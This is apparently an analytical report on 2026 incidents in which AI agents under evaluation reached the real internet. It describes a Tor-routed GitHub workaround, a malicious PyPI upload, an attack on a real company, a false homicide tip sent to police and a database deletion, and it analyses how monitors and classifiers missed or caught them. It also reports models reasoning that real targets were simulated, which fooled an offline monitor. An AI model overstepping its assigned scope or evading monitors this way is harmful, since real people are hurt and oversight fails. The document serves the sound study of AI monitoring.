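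AISI was by far the quickest to notice, partly through luck. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, which the agent had used to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, its traffic would probably have looked much like the tool downloads that AISI allowed.

Detection took about three days. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found the malicious code it had proposed to a public project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general monitoring and that a monitor built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. AISI (2026) has since reported extensive work on its monitoring and sandboxing.

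Anthropic began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months. Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic could initially reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the activity. Automated defences elsewhere limited the damage without revealing that an AI agent had caused it. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, and the Philadelphia police website marked the false tip as spam. Neither system needed to identify the source to do this, and the spam label kept the tip from investigators who might have asked where it came from.

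Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites TechCrunch's report that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku 4.5 sent it. The police heard about it on 7 October according to press reports, or on 8 October according to Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized the company for the delay.

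### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To finish quickly, the company used an AI agent for the search. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. They included the January incident with the early Opus 4.6.

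The company then cast a much wider net, over roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all the transcripts of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to security, training environments and logs from subagents. The search had two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
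2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four known cases provide only limited evidence of how well the search works. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

The first stage relied on finding web addresses, which should be absent from a sealed test environment. It would work much less well on agents that have web access for their jobs, because almost all of their transcripts would contain web addresses. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, almost three weeks before it reportedly discovered the police tip. Even if the search included the transcript of the tip, a threshold set at break-ins as serious as the four incidents could have excluded it, because Haiku 4.5 only filled in a public form.

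Delayed review also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a review that lagged an hour behind the agent could have stopped most of that work. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a single request, so the same review would have come long after the deletion.

### Testing monitors on the recorded attacks

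Anthropic also tested whether the monitors it uses elsewhere would have caught its first three incidents. Auto mode's classifier and the cyber classifiers that ship with Anthropic's released models both work live. The cyber classifiers block prohibited security work such as writing malware. A third monitor works offline, using Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts and passing what it flags through a second filter.

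| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto-mode classifier | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Missed; flagged about 1% of actions | Caught; flagged about 50% of actions in the attack | Caught, after the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers scored perfectly, but they blocked each run within the first 7,000 tokens, before the agent had done anything wrong, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The classifiers detect attacks, which the agent had been assigned to carry out, so they would have stopped the exercise even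 if the agent had never left it. For that reason, Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations.

That tradeoff is sensible for an ordinary customer, since few people need an agent that attacks computers. But the result provides little evidence about unassigned actions in general, because a cyber classifier isn't designed to flag an agent that sends an invitation nobody requested or deletes the wrong storage volume.

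Auto mode comes closer to checking whether an action suits the task. Anthropic considers it successful in the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents. In a limited number of reruns that continued after the classifier blocked an action, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, and the classifier blocked those too.

The classifier largely failed with the internal research model. Anthropic suggests this was because the run looked unusually like a normal capture-the-flag exercise and the classifier had been instructed not to block intended exercise activities. A 7% denial rate might still have brought in a person eventually, because auto mode hands over to a person after 20 blocks in a session. If the blocks were evenly spread, the twentieth would come after about 285 actions, and the agent could have done a great deal by then.

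The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Given the same transcript without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. The internal research model's reasoning instead helped the monitor, which flagged that run only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the user messages, tool calls or tool results. Anthropic thinks this may be because those parts of the transcript showed little evidence of harm.

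In these three transcripts, running the monitor both with and without the reasoning and acting on either alarm would have caught every incident, so the Mythos 5 case isn't a good reason for monitors to ignore the reasoning. Running the monitor both ways would also raise more false alarms, but the published results don't include how many.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in simulated versions of AISI's test. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid justifications to conclude that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

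Anthropic built its newest live monitors after the July incidents to detect sandbox escapes and unexpected internet access. When one of them flags an action in an evaluation, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitors reliably caught the behaviour recorded in the incidents, but Anthropic designed them with those incidents in mind, so this is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. The same applies to the tools that, according to Bot Mutiny, blocked every case in Anthropic's October report. Anthropic seems to share this caution, since it is keeping its internal evaluations off the live internet until it has confirmed that its monitoring works reliably.

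### Why rare harm is hard to find

As with Sentinel, even an accurate monitor's alarms can be mostly false if harmful calls are rare. Let h be the share of calls that are harmful, d the share of harmful calls the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless calls it flags by mistake. Then the share of alarms that are real is

hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

Suppose a company's agents make 10 million calls a month, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful calls but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones. It would raise 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. At three minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 500 hours a month.

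Now suppose the same number of harmful calls leave a signal typical of an isolation break, such as a connection from a machine that should be offline. Harmless work almost never produces that signal, so the false-alarm rate might be one in 10 million.

| Illustrative case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls look normal | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
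| Harmful calls leave a distinctive signal | 90 | about 1 | 99% |

The monitor catches the same share of harmful calls in both cases, but a person could realistically examine every alarm only in the second case. To make half the alarms real in the first case, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1,000 to 9 per million harmless calls.

Nobody has a good figure for h. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's offline monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs and transferring data without authorization in less than 0.0002%. The one in 100,000 used above lies between these two upper limits. However, they cover only what the monitoring detected, and many circumvented restrictions do no harm.

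False alarms are less of a burden when no person has to deal with them. In Anthropic's first published test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of real calls. At that rate, it would block about 40,000 of the company's 10 million calls. An agent can often respond to a wrong block by trying a safer method, but when a later review raises an alarm, someone has to decide what happened.

A second filter can help, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it removed 99% of the false alarms in the example and kept 90% of the real ones, people would receive 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones. If the same misleading explanation causes both filters to make the same mistake, the second adds little.

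Reviewing whole sequences instead of single calls may also help separate harmful work from normal work. In November 2025, CyberScoop quoted Klein, of Anthropic, as saying that the company looks at a number of prompts and answers together, because a single request, such as one about scanning for vulnerabilities, could be malicious or ethical. In the PocketOS case, a request to delete a volume is ordinary on its own, but much less ordinary right after a search through unrelated files for a token.

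Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they get used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to check the environments in which it trains models. By the spring of 2026, faults in these environments were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. Those warnings were about flawed training tasks, not harmful calls, but a reviewer who expects 99 out of 100 alarms to be false is likely to make the same mistake.

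### Giving the monitor the task's scope

An unassigned action is wrong only because it falls outside the assignment, so a monitor that is given the assignment should miss fewer of these actions and raise fewer false alarms. In August, Anthropic asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to give their monitors the scope of each exercise and to end any run that goes beyond it. Anthropic presents this as good practice and reports no comparison of monitors with and without the scope.

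The case for monitoring is strong where someone can list the permitted targets. A simple program with such a list would have flagged Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, the upload to PyPI and the internal model's scan of about 9,000 targets. Unlike the cyber classifiers, it would also have ignored attacks on the exercise's own machines. But the prompts in these incidents never stated which systems were in scope, so the testers would have had to write the list first.

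The evidence comes mainly from permission checks. Kanchi's judge, which had a written record of who was responsible for what, let no crossings through, and *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* found that stating the scope helped. Both results concern decisions about single calls, so they support giving a monitor the scope but don't show how much it would help in reviewing long transcripts. A direct test would run one monitor over the same transcripts with and without the scope, and count the misses and false alarms. The transcripts should include many uneventful runs, because Anthropic's test on three attacks could not measure how often the monitors would interrupt normal work.

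A vague scope may even do harm. If Anthropic's explanation for auto mode's failure with the internal research model is right, the classifier treated capture-the-flag activities as allowed but could not distinguish the exercise's targets from others, so it let real attacks through as part of the exercise.

A list of permitted sites would not have been enough at AISI either. GitHub might well have been on the list, because it is an obvious place to download tools, but the agent misused it by posting messages and proposing code. The scope would have had to allow downloads from GitHub while forbidding posts.

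The police tip shows how easily a list of banned actions can omit a harmful one. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions to Haiku 4.5 banned logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent a few sentences through a public form. A monitor that checked only those rules could have approved the submission, unless it classified a false tip to a murder inquiry as destructive.
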